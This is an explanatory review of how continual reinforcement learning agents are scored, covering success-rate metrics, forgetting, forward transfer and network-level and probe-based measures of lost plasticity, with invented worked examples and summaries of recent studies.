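# Network-level measures of trainability in the evaluation of continual reinforcement learning

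## Continual reinforcement learning and how its agents are scored

Continual reinforcement learning trains one program, the agent, on a sequence of tasks. A simulated robot arm may learn to hammer, then to close a tap, then to shut a window, using the same neural network throughout. Researchers usually judge such an agent by how often it succeeds at the tasks. In recent years they have also begun to ask whether the network can still learn anything new. They call this capacity trainability, meaning how much a network, starting from its present weights, can reduce its error or raise its reward on a new task within a fixed amount of training. Loss of plasticity is the decline of trainability over a long sequence of tasks. An agent can keep succeeding while its trainability falls, so researchers have proposed measures that they compute from the network's internals, without using the agent's score.

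### Agents, returns and tasks

Reinforcement learning is learning from trial, error and reward. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition of the return, the quantity that the agent tries to make large:

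$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight. When researchers evaluate a trained agent, they often leave out the discount and add up the rewards of one episode, a single run through the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The value of a state is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows its policy.

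Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for both the policy and the value function. The policy network takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action, or a setting for each motor if the agent is a robot. The value network takes in a state and outputs an estimate of the return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains the two together. The value network supplies the expected return, and the policy network learns to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The two networks can differ greatly in size, so reports of a measurement need to specify which network was measured. For example, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) used PPO with a policy network of 386 parameters and a value network of 33,793 on CartPole, a small benchmark in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

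Khetarpal and colleagues define a task as a decision problem in which the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. In a task sequence, some of these change at every switch. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) uses a sequence of ten manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, repeated twice, with one million training steps per task on each pass and twenty million in all. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) adopts a much longer sequence from earlier work, in which the agent cycles through six Atari video games five times, playing each for 50 million frames per cycle. Nisioti and colleagues instead make new tasks from an old one by adding a fixed random offset to everything the agent observes, changing a physical quantity such as the length of the pole, or reversing the order of the actions. They never tell the agent that a switch has happened.

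Success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the task's goal. In Continual World, an attempt succeeds or fails depending on how far the relevant object is from its target position. Success rates always lie between 0 and 1. Return is finer-grained, but its scale depends on the task, so an average of raw returns over several video games means little. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, lists average cumulative reward as the usual performance measure outside robotics and average success rate within it. Where only returns are available, researchers can rescale them before averaging them. Nisioti and colleagues, for example, set 0 at the return of an untrained network and 1 at the average result of the best method they tested.

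### The standard scores

Success rate and return both describe one task at a time. To score a whole sequence, the field borrowed from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who worked on image classifiers. Their procedure is to train on $N$ tasks in order and, after each one, to test on all $N$. Write $p_{i,j}$ for the performance on task $j$ once training on task $i$ has ended. The results fill a square table. Here is an invented one for three tasks, with success rates as entries:

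| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Average success at the end is the mean of the bottom row, here 0.70:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_{N,j}$$

Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal, that is, the final performance on each task with the performance just after the agent trained on it:

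$$BWT = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(p_{N,j} - p_{j,j}\right)$$

In the example this gives $(-0.4 - 0.1)/2 = -0.25$. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means that later training improved the agent at earlier tasks. Most reinforcement learning papers reverse the sign and report forgetting directly, but their formulas give different numbers. Wołczyk and colleagues divide by $N$ instead of $N-1$, which turns 0.25 into 0.17. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts any improvement as zero, so gains on one task cannot offset losses on another. *ACCRUE* (2026), a paper on continual training of large robot models, averages the drop over every later stage of the sequence, so temporary dips count too.

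Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, or the agent's average success on each task right after training on it. Dividing by $N$ makes average success at the end equal to learning accuracy minus forgetting, which in the example is $0.87 - 0.17 = 0.70$. An agent that learned each task less well but forgot nothing could also score 0.70.

Forward transfer is meant to capture how earlier tasks help with later ones, and here the formulas differ in kind. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato look at performance on a task just before the agent starts training on it, and subtract $b_j$, the performance of an untrained network:

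$$FWT = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(p_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

If the untrained network never succeeds, the example gives $(0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15$. Many papers call this zero-shot transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues look instead at the learning curve during training on the new task:

$$FT_j = \frac{AUC_j - AUC_j^{b}}{1 - AUC_j^{b}}$$

$AUC_j$, the area under the curve, is the agent's average success rate over its million steps on task $j$, and $AUC_j^{b}$ is the same average for a reference agent that trains on task $j$ alone. If the reference agent averages 0.50 and the continual agent 0.55, forward transfer is 0.10. A negative value means the agent learned more slowly than it would have from scratch. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated from experiments on pairs of tasks that a good method should reach a forward transfer of about 0.46 on their twenty-task sequence.

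Other papers use the term "forward transfer" for different quantities. *ACCRUE* reports the average success rate during training without subtracting a single-task reference, so readers must make that comparison themselves. Pan and colleagues define forward transfer as the change that training on one task makes to performance on all later tasks. Forward transfer scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula. All scores that compare tasks also assume clear boundaries between them, and *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) notes that forgetting and forward transfer are not well defined when those boundaries blur.

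Of these scores, the Continual World version of forward transfer comes closest to measuring trainability, because it compares learning on a new task with learning from scratch. But it also reflects skills kept from earlier tasks. An agent that already knows how to grip an object starts ahead, which can offset a loss of trainability in its network.

### Forgetting, failing to fit and failing to generalise

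An agent that does badly late in a sequence may have one of three quite different problems.

Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks. For example, the arm could hammer after the first task but no longer can after the tenth, because later training overwrote weights that hammering relied on.

Loss of trainability is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It is usually measured against a newly initialised network of the same design, given the same training budget. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define loss of plasticity as the error of a network already trained on earlier tasks, after training on the latest task, minus the error of the new network after the same training. This measure leaves out performance on earlier tasks. A network might keep its old abilities while becoming steadily less able to acquire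 new ones, as Lillo and Cheney (2025) point out in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*. The cleanest test uses random labels, as described by Liu and Mou (2026) in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* Each image gets an arbitrary label, and every new task reshuffles the labels. The network can only memorise, because there is no pattern to discover, so a rising error from task to task can only mean that it is getting worse at fitting.

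A network that has lost generalisability fits its new training data as well as a fresh one would, but does worse on inputs it has not seen. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, produced this effect by training image classifiers first on a fraction of a dataset, in some runs with up to half the labels replaced at random, and then on the full, correctly labelled dataset. The classifiers matched the near-perfect training accuracy of fresh networks but scored lower on test images. Techniques designed to preserve trainability reduced training error faster, but none improved the test results. Loss of trainability and loss of generalisability can also occur together. Klein and colleagues cite a study of PPO by Juliani and Ash in which training and test performance both fell as the environment changed more.

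Some authors use "plasticity" to mean both fitting and generalising, while *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) treats it as a synonym for trainability. The narrower usage suits reinforcement learning because the agent gathers its own data and, as *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) observes, many environments have no clean split between training and test data.

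Ash and Adams reported in 2020 that networks trained first on part of the data generalise worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) then showed that ordinary deep learning methods lose the ability to learn new things when trained on sequences of tasks made from standard image datasets. Researchers have since studied this loss in language models, at first with small models and synthetic text and then, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), with realistic text in several languages.

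### Looking inside the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called the weight matrix $W$, adds a list of offsets $b$, and passes every result through a fixed function $f$:

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one unit, and $h$ becomes the input to the next layer. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so a unit can output zero on some inputs or on all of them. In a value network, the last step is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. If two different states produce nearly the same activations in that layer, the network will struggle to give them different values, which is one reason to examine activations.

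Training changes the weights step by step. The loss is a number for how wrong the network's outputs are, and the gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights and offsets, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes back a gradient of zero, so its incoming weights stop changing.

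Several of the proposed measures rest on singular values, which give the strengths of a matrix's independent directions. Any matrix $A$ is a sum of simple pieces:

$$A = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

The vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of $v_1, v_2, \dots$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$ are the weights of the pieces. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 1 and 1, so its two directions are equally strong. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has singular values 2 and 0, because its second row repeats the first. The matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) has singular values 1.9 and 0.1. It strictly has two independent directions, but for most practical purposes it has little more than one. Formulas for effective rank turn this kind of judgement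 into a number. Researchers apply them to weight matrices and to the representation matrix, which holds a layer's activations on a batch of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit.

A network-level measure is a number that researchers compute from weights, activations, gradients or curvature (how the gradient changes as the weights move), without using the agent's score. Success rate, return and learning speed are behavioural measures, which require the agent to act. Nisioti and colleagues report behavioural measures (learning accuracy, forgetting and zero-shot transfer) alongside network-level ones (the typical size of the weights, the rank of a matrix built from gradients, and the share of nearly silent units). To compute the share of nearly silent units, they run the same 512 states, collected by a randomly acting agent, through every saved copy of the policy network. Because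 the states never change, a change in the share reflects a change in the network and not in the situations the agent visits.

Measures of this kind need no further training of the agent. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that many of them depend on the network and the inputs, but not on the correct answers in the new task. Those measures therefore give the same reading for two tasks with the same inputs and opposite answers, even if the network could learn one easily and the other hardly at all.

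## What task success can hide

A success rate measures whether an agent can reach its goal after using up its training budget. It can stay level during a long decline in trainability for several reasons.

### Two agents with the same success rate

In an invented example, agents A and B each train on a sequence of equally hard tasks, with a budget of 5 million steps per task. On every task, an agent fails until it has trained for long enough, and from then on it succeeds 90% of the time. Neither agent forgets a task. Agent A always needs 1 million steps, while agent B needs 1 million for the first task and 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 million for the next four.

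| Task | Steps A needs (millions) | Steps B needs (millions) | Final success of A | Final success of B | B's average success during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After five tasks, both agents have the same standard scores, with an average success of 0.90, a learning accuracy of 0.90 and no forgetting. But the number of steps B needs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 per task. The sixth task would take 5.6 million steps, more than the budget allows, so B fails it. B's average success then drops to 0.75, but its backward transfer is still zero because that formula leaves out the last task.

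The decline was visible in learning speed from the second task onwards. If a fresh network needs 1 million steps, as A does, B's forward transfer under the Continual World formula is −0.26 on the second task and −1.93 on the fifth. Behavioural measures can therefore detect a decline that end-of-training success does not reveal. Real learning curves are noisier than these, though, and skills kept from earlier tasks can mask slower learning.

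### Budgets, ceilings and averages

How soon B fails a task depends on the step budget. With 1.5 million steps per task, B would have failed the third task. Doubling the budget to 10 million would have let it pass the sixth and seventh tasks, but it would still have failed the eighth. Researchers usually choose generous budgets to give every method a fair chance to learn, but with a short sequence of tasks, a generous budget can easily hide a slow decline. In experiments on image classification and reinforcement learning, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard methods gradually lose plasticity until the networks learn no better than a shallow network. A test with only a handful of tasks may end well before that point.

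Success rates near the ceiling can also hide differences between methods. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of training a large robot model on a sequence of tasks. On one set of tasks the model started with a success rate of 56.9%, and the seven methods finished between 66.0% and 81.2%. On another set it started at 83.0%, and the same methods finished between 86.2% and 89.8%. The gap between the best and worst methods was about 15 points on the first set and under 4 on the second. Real differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but the second set also left much less room for the methods to differ. Hu and colleagues were aware of the issue and picked training tasks on which initial success was neither close to zero nor saturated.

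Average success also depends on both how hard the tasks are and how well the agent learns. Suppose a fresh network would reach 0.6 on each of the first three tasks in a sequence and 0.9 on each of the last three. An agent that scores 0.6 on the early tasks and 0.8 on the late ones appears to be improving, but it has fallen behind a fresh network on the late tasks. If the hard tasks come last, an agent that learns as well as ever will appear to get worse. Evaluators can account for task difficulty by comparing each result with a fresh network's result on the same task, or by returning the agent to a task it has met before.

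### Cycling through Atari games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did both in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one of the older demonstrations of the problem in reinforcement learning. They used Rainbow, an agent built on the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, which trains a network to estimate the value of each possible action. The agent played five or ten Atari games in sequence, each for 20 million frames, and then repeated the cycle. They compared it with an idealised agent that got a newly initialised network when the game switched.

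Rainbow learned well on its first visit to the games, but with each return it learned more slowly and finished with a lower score. Task difficulty cannot explain this decline, because the games were the same every time. Forgetting alone cannot explain it either, because an agent that had completely forgotten a game should learn it about as quickly as it did the first time. Rainbow did worse than that, which suggests a loss of trainability.

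Anyone who had stopped the experiment after one pass through the games would have reported a capable agent. Abbas and colleagues plotted each game separately because raw scores from different games cannot be meaningfully averaged. They found no loss of plasticity when the agent switched between variants of a single game, Freeway or Space Invaders, so the size of the change at a switch seems to matter. They averaged over only five runs, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the curve for any particular game.

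### Declines that wait for the next task

The Atari experiment repeated the same games. Often tasks don't repeat, and a network's condition matters only when a new task arrives.

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, studied this in MiniGrid, a family of small grid-world puzzles where an agent must find keys, open doors and fetch objects. For each task, they trained one policy with PPO, made many slightly altered copies, and kept an archive of about 256 that still solved the task but behaved differently from one another. When a new task arrived, they briefly trained a varied handful of policies from the archives to see how each adapted. The policy that had scored highest on its original task was often not the one that adapted best, even among closely related, competent policies. Current success was therefore a poor guide to which policy would learn the next task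 best. Part of the difference probably comes from skill rather than trainability, since some policies already behave in ways that suit the new task.

Supervised learning offers a parallel. Researchers who pretrain a network commonly keep the saved copy with the lowest validation loss, meaning the lowest error on data held back from training. In experiments on time series, *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports that networks adapted better to later data when the copy was instead chosen by an estimate of how much the network could still learn to fit.

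A plateau in the score can be misleading even when the task never changes. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) trained simulated bodies to walk, run and hop with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control. As the network learned, its weights grew, more of its units became inactive and its activations became less varied, even in periods when the return looked stable. On their own, these trends show only that the network was changing in ways that other researchers have linked to lost plasticity. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with the AltNet method, which keeps two networks and periodically resets one while the other acts. On a task in which a four-legged body learns to run, returns levelled off after roughly 500,000 steps. The researchers switched off the resets at 400,000 steps in some runs and at 600,000 in others. In both cases the return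 later declined, though the plateau gave no reason to expect this, while agents that kept resetting held their level.

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, showed that choosing an agent by its early score can select the wrong one. They ran DQN for 10 million steps but chose its hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a designer fixes before training) by its performance in the first 100,000. One task was a game of catching falling objects, in which two entries of the agent's observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The chosen agents did well during the tuning period and collapsed afterwards. The same thing happened in a pole-balancing task that never changed. In a third experiment, SAC learned to make a four-legged body walk, and the task switched to running halfway through the million steps. The tuned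 agent learned to walk faster than one with standard settings, but then learned almost nothing about running.

Short tuning periods tended to favour large learning rates. In the catching game, the best rate over the first 1% of the run was 0.001, while the best rate over the whole run was 0.0001. Some of the collapse may therefore be due to instability rather than lost trainability, although most of the techniques designed to preserve plasticity did improve the results. Researchers normally tune their agents over the full length of the experiment, which selects settings that work well for that length. The published curves therefore give little indication of what would happen if the runs continued.

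### Pretrained robot models

Large pretrained models make success rates even harder to interpret, because such a model may be good at a task before it has trained on it. Hu and colleagues studied a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers pretrain these models on large collections of images, text and robot recordings. Hu and colleagues examined sequential fine-tuning, in which the model learns one task after another by reinforcement learning with no special protection against forgetting.

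Their main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. One suite varies where objects are, another varies which object the arm must move, and the last has longer tasks with several steps. They first trained the model on a few demonstrations so it could sometimes succeed. Then it practised five tasks per suite in a fixed order, for 10,240 episodes per task, or 5,120 in the long-horizon suite. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They froze the original weights and trained only a small add-on to each weight matrix, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The figures below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

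| Suite | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after all five tasks | Forgetting | Success with a separate add-on per task | Success when training on all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| Long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

The negative forgetting figure means that the model got slightly better at earlier tasks during simple sequential fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues also credit this method with high plasticity.

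The success rates support part of that claim. The model gained 24.3 points on the spatial suite and 37.6 on the object suite, so it was learning. The evidence is much weaker on the long-horizon suite. A model that learned nothing would have scored 83.0% there, so the 89.8% in the table reflects a gain of only 6.8 points.

The column for separate add-ons offers a better test, although Hu and colleagues included it for another purpose. This method trains a new add-on for each task on top of the same frozen model, so every task starts from the same pretrained weights. It therefore serves as a baseline, as a fresh network does for smaller agents. If learning earlier tasks had damaged the model's ability to learn later ones, sequential fine-tuning should have ended with lower scores than separate add-ons. Its scores were slightly higher on all three suites, by between 0.8 and 1.6 points, which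 is within about two standard errors. Over five tasks, there is no sign of a loss of learning ability that affected final success.

That comparison still cannot rule out slower learning. Each task had the same large training budget, and Hu and colleagues report success at the end of it, so a model that needed 2,000 episodes for the first task and 6,000 for the fifth would produce the same table. Practice on earlier tasks also gave sequential fine-tuning a head start. On the object suite, its success on a task just before training on it was on average 7.1 points higher than the original model's, which could hide a modest decline in learning speed.

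The gap between sequential and joint training is ambiguous for the same reason. Training on all tasks at once gave somewhat higher success. In the three settings with the largest gaps, about five points, Hu and colleagues doubled the number of episodes on the worst task, and the gaps closed. They conclude that the sequentially trained model was not stuck in a poor solution, which seems right, and suggest that joint training may be more efficient because the tasks help one another. But agent B in the invented example would also have passed its sixth task with twice the budget, so extra training can close a gap whether or not trainability has declined. Shuffling the order of the spatial tasks left average success between 79.8% and 81.2%, but this does not settle the matter either, because some task always comes last and the average hides the success rate on that task.

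Hu and colleagues also trained the model on a sequence of 30 tasks from the three suites. This run is the most interesting for plasticity because a slow decline has more time to show. They report it as a test of retention, however, and found that the model still performed well on the tasks after learning all 30. High final success on the late tasks would suggest that the model could still learn them, unless it could already do them. Measuring trainability would require knowing how many episodes the thirtieth task took and how many the original model would have needed for it. Their graphs of forgetting in the shorter runs also omit how well the model first learned each task, since every curve starts at 100% whether the success rate just after learning was 95% or 60%.

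Hu and colleagues explain the good plasticity in terms of capacity. An episode that ends in success or failure carries at most one bit of information, so five tasks of 10,240 episodes supply about 50,000 bits. The add-ons contain around 100 million parameters, far more than enough to store what the model could learn. This helps to explain why a small add-on does not hold the model back. It is less relevant to whether the model stays trainable, since a network can have plenty of spare parameters and still respond poorly to gradient steps. They also examined the structure of the weight changes, though mainly to explain why the model forgets so little.

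Low forgetting scores need the same caution as high success rates. In one variation, Hu and colleagues replaced the large model with a small network of 12 million parameters, pretrained to a success rate of 66.8%. After five tasks its average success was 13.1%, yet its forgetting score was only 11.4 points. These figures imply that its success just after training on each task averaged about 22%. The forgetting score was low because the network had hardly learned the tasks. One possible reason is lost trainability. Another is that its pretrained skill collapsed early, and an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from when only success is rewarded.

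Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found the same pattern with a different training method. Their robot models learned from demonstrations, not rewards, and also trained on a stored sample of old data. Liu, Kim and colleagues compared a pretrained model with one of the same design trained from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, average success was 0.86 for the pretrained model and 0.66 for the other, but forgetting was slightly negative for both, at −0.03 and −0.04. The researchers point out that a consistently bad policy can get the same forgetting score as a consistently good one, and that low forgetting sometimes results from a failure to learn.

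### Poor scores with other causes

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low or falling score that the network has lost its trainability. Two recent test environments show how easily this could happen.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgarCL, an environment built from the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells while avoiding larger ones. The game never ends, and as the cell grows it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game for 160 million frames, with ten runs of each, and none learned an effective policy. An agent that never learned to play cannot have lost that ability over time, so poor results like these are not evidence of declining plasticity.

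They then made the game easier by adding pellets and having them reappear more often. PPO now learned a reasonable policy, but its performance began to drop before 100 million frames. Three techniques for preserving plasticity, each of which refreshes part of the network during training, prevented the drop. Lost plasticity may therefore well have contributed to the drop, although Mohamed and colleagues did not test for it directly. Even with these techniques, PPO's scores remained poor, and it showed little sign of learning in a harder version of the game. Mohamed and colleagues think the main obstacles are probably other problems, such as exploration and working out which of many past actions led to a reward.

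Another experiment shows that a score can fall without any loss of trainability. PPO policies were frozen after 32 and 48 million steps and then kept playing. They did well at first and later collapsed. Their trainability could not have changed, because their weights had not changed, only the situation they faced. With four opponents instead of eight, the frozen policy held up.

*Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes the causes easier to separate because its designers can control how much the agent sees. It describes a grid world in which an agent collects valuable mushrooms and avoids poisonous ones. In one version, the best mushrooms grow back slowly on the far side of a gap. With a wide view, DQN performed about as well as a search program that knew the whole map. Its score fell as the view narrowed, and with the narrowest views it did worse than simple baselines. The agent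 could no longer see whether the valuable mushrooms had grown back, and it had no memory.

In a second version the values of the mushrooms switch periodically, so the agent has to keep relearning what to collect. PPO's average reward fell steadily as the switches went on, which Tang and colleagues interpret as dramatic loss of plasticity. A penalty that pulls the weights back towards their initial values stopped the fall completely, but the agent still scored well below the search program. PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, also showed no decline and came close to the search program's score. When Tang and colleagues froze this agent halfway through, its reward dropped sharply, which confirms that it had been relearning at each switch and had not just settled on one good policy.

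For their hardest version, Tang and colleagues created an endless series of new tasks. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one replaces it, with a new colour and a new pattern of rewards. None of the PPO agents showed any loss of plasticity over 10 million steps, but none did better than a simple search program with the same limited view, though the program knew the current rewards. Tang and colleagues attributed the poor results to the difficulty of adapting quickly while remembering and exploring a large world.

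## Direct tests of whether a network can still learn

Poor exploration, limited observations or a hard task can all produce the same low scores as lost trainability. To find out whether trainability has declined, researchers train the network on a chosen task and measure how well it does within a fixed training budget. The tests differ in what the network trains on and what the result is compared with. Researchers judge internal measures against these tests, and the extra training the tests require is the main reason for wanting internal measures.

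### Comparison with a fresh network

Since researchers usually define lost plasticity by comparison with a fresh network, the most direct test trains both networks on a new task $j$ with the same budget and subtracts one score from the other:

$$\Delta_j = S_j - S_j^{\text{fresh}}$$

The score $S$ can be the final success rate, the return or the average over the learning curve. Forward transfer in Continual World is a rescaled version of that average.

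Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy they collected states and the returns that followed, then trained a separate network to predict the returns, switching to the next policy's data every 1,000 iterations. A network that started each prediction problem with fresh weights fitted them all, but one that kept its weights took longer and longer to fit them. The problems were closely related, so one would expect practice on one to help with the next.

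The comparison is harder to interpret with whole agents. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) picked 24 simulated robot tasks that a fresh agent could learn almost perfectly in 3 million steps. In 780 experiments, they trained an agent on one task and then another, and compared its success on the second task with that of a fresh agent. The shortfall depended heavily on the pair of tasks. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely led to a shortfall in either position. Agents fell short on pushing tasks that came second, but pushing tasks that came first did little to impair learning of the next task. Sweeping tasks were learned less well when they came second and also impaired learning of the next task when they came first. PPO generally had larger shortfalls than SAC.

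Ahn and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms on a sequence of three tasks. After learning to sweep an object into a hole, the agents failed completely at pushing one around a wall, but they did much better on the third task, closing a window. If the first task had damaged the network's general ability to learn, they should have done poorly on the third too. The researchers call the effect negative transfer and argue that how well an agent learns a task depends on which task came before. Poor performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of a general decline, and a convincing test needs several different tasks.

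Methods that protect old skills can also impair learning on new tasks. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents cook and deliver soup together in a simulated kitchen. One method tested was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On easy kitchens, its forward transfer was −0.58, compared with −0.32 for plain sequential training. Over 10 tasks, EWC scored 1.60 and a variant whose old penalties fade scored 1.55, where 1 is the output of a single ideal cook. Over 100 tasks, EWC scored 0.23 and the variant scored 1.45. EWC's accumulated penalties had nearly frozen the shared layers. A network in that state might learn well without the penalty, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the weights themselves can still learn should test a copy with the penalty removed.

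The optimiser may also impair learning on a new task, because common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients that may no longer suit it. Lillo and Cheney compared their method with agents trained from scratch on every task, and with an agent that kept its weights but cleared the optimiser's state at each task switch. Comparing this last agent with one that keeps both its weights and its optimiser state shows how much of a shortfall comes from the optimiser.

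Training a fresh network for every task roughly doubles the computation. Some of the Atari runs by Abbas and colleagues took 50 days. Instead of running their baseline, an agent with repeated resets, they recorded a fresh agent's learning curve on each game once and reused it for every later visit. This is sensible for a game that never changes, but it leaves out the variation that real resets would have shown.

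### Repeating the same tasks

When a task is repeated, the first visit can serve as the baseline for later ones. Tomilin and colleagues trained their agents on ten easy kitchens in a fixed order and repeated the sequence up to ten times, with 100 million steps per visit and 10 billion in all. Each agent learned with its own copy of PPO, without protection against forgetting.

For visit $v$ to a task, counting the first visit as 0, let $\bar r_v(t)$ be the average reward over the first $t$ steps, after some smoothing. Let $AUC_v$ be the area under that curve over the whole visit of $L$ steps, and let $AUC_v^{\text{raw}}$ be the total unsmoothed reward. The scores are:

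$$\text{AUC-loss}_v = 1 - \frac{AUC_v}{AUC_0}$$

$$FPR_v = \frac{\bar r_v(L)}{\bar r_0(L)}, \qquad RAUC_v = \frac{AUC_v^{\text{raw}}}{AUC_0^{\text{raw}}}$$

FPR stands for final-performance ratio and RAUC for raw-AUC ratio. An agent that learns as well as it did the first time has an AUC-loss of 0 and ratios of 1. Tomilin and colleagues averaged each score over all later visits and all ten kitchens, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs:

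| Times through the sequence | AUC-loss | Final-performance ratio | Raw-AUC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.166 ± 0.052 | 0.926 ± 0.111 | 0.901 ± 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.201 ± 0.018 | 0.891 ± 0.066 | 0.872 ± 0.070 |

After three passes, only the AUC-loss shows a clear decline, since the intervals for both ratios include 1. After ten passes, all three measures show one. The last row averages nine return visits, so performance on the tenth visit may have been worse than these averages.

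The AUC-loss is larger than the other two scores imply because it uses a running average, which counts early rewards repeatedly. A reward earned a tenth of the way through a visit has a weight of about 2.3, one earned halfway through about 0.7, and one earned at the end almost none. The score therefore mostly reflects how quickly the agent starts earning rewards. The final-performance ratio has a misleading name. If the code follows the published formula, it compares average rewards over whole visits, much as the raw-AUC ratio does, so neither isolates performance at the end of a visit.

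Results also differed widely between kitchens, which the averages don't show. Two of the ten showed almost no change over ten visits, while in four the agents clearly failed to get back to their first score. Tomilin and colleagues note that the overall loss is smaller than in earlier studies, and suspect that this is because their network has a separate output layer for each task. That design also makes the test harder to interpret, because an agent returning to a kitchen reuses the output layer it trained there, and this head start could mask some lost trainability.

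Repeating a task removes differences in difficulty, but the result still depends on what happens between visits. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, ten variants of Breakout caused Rainbow a clear loss, especially those that gave the player new ways to control the ball, while the variants of Freeway did not.

### Probe tasks on a saved copy

Researchers can pause training, copy the network, train the copy on a probe task and then discard it, rather than wait for a task to return. The original network then resumes training unchanged.

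Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, used targets that have nothing to do with the agent's own task. They took a saved agent, drew states from its replay buffer (its store of past experience) and trained the copy for 50,000 steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. Their measure is the error that remains:

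$$C = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(g_{\theta'}(x) - f(x))^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is a random target function, $x$ is a state, and $g_{\theta'}$ is the copy after training. Despite the name "target-fitting capacity", a higher $C$ means the network fits worse. On average, copies from later in training fit modestly worse in most Atari games, for all three agents tested.

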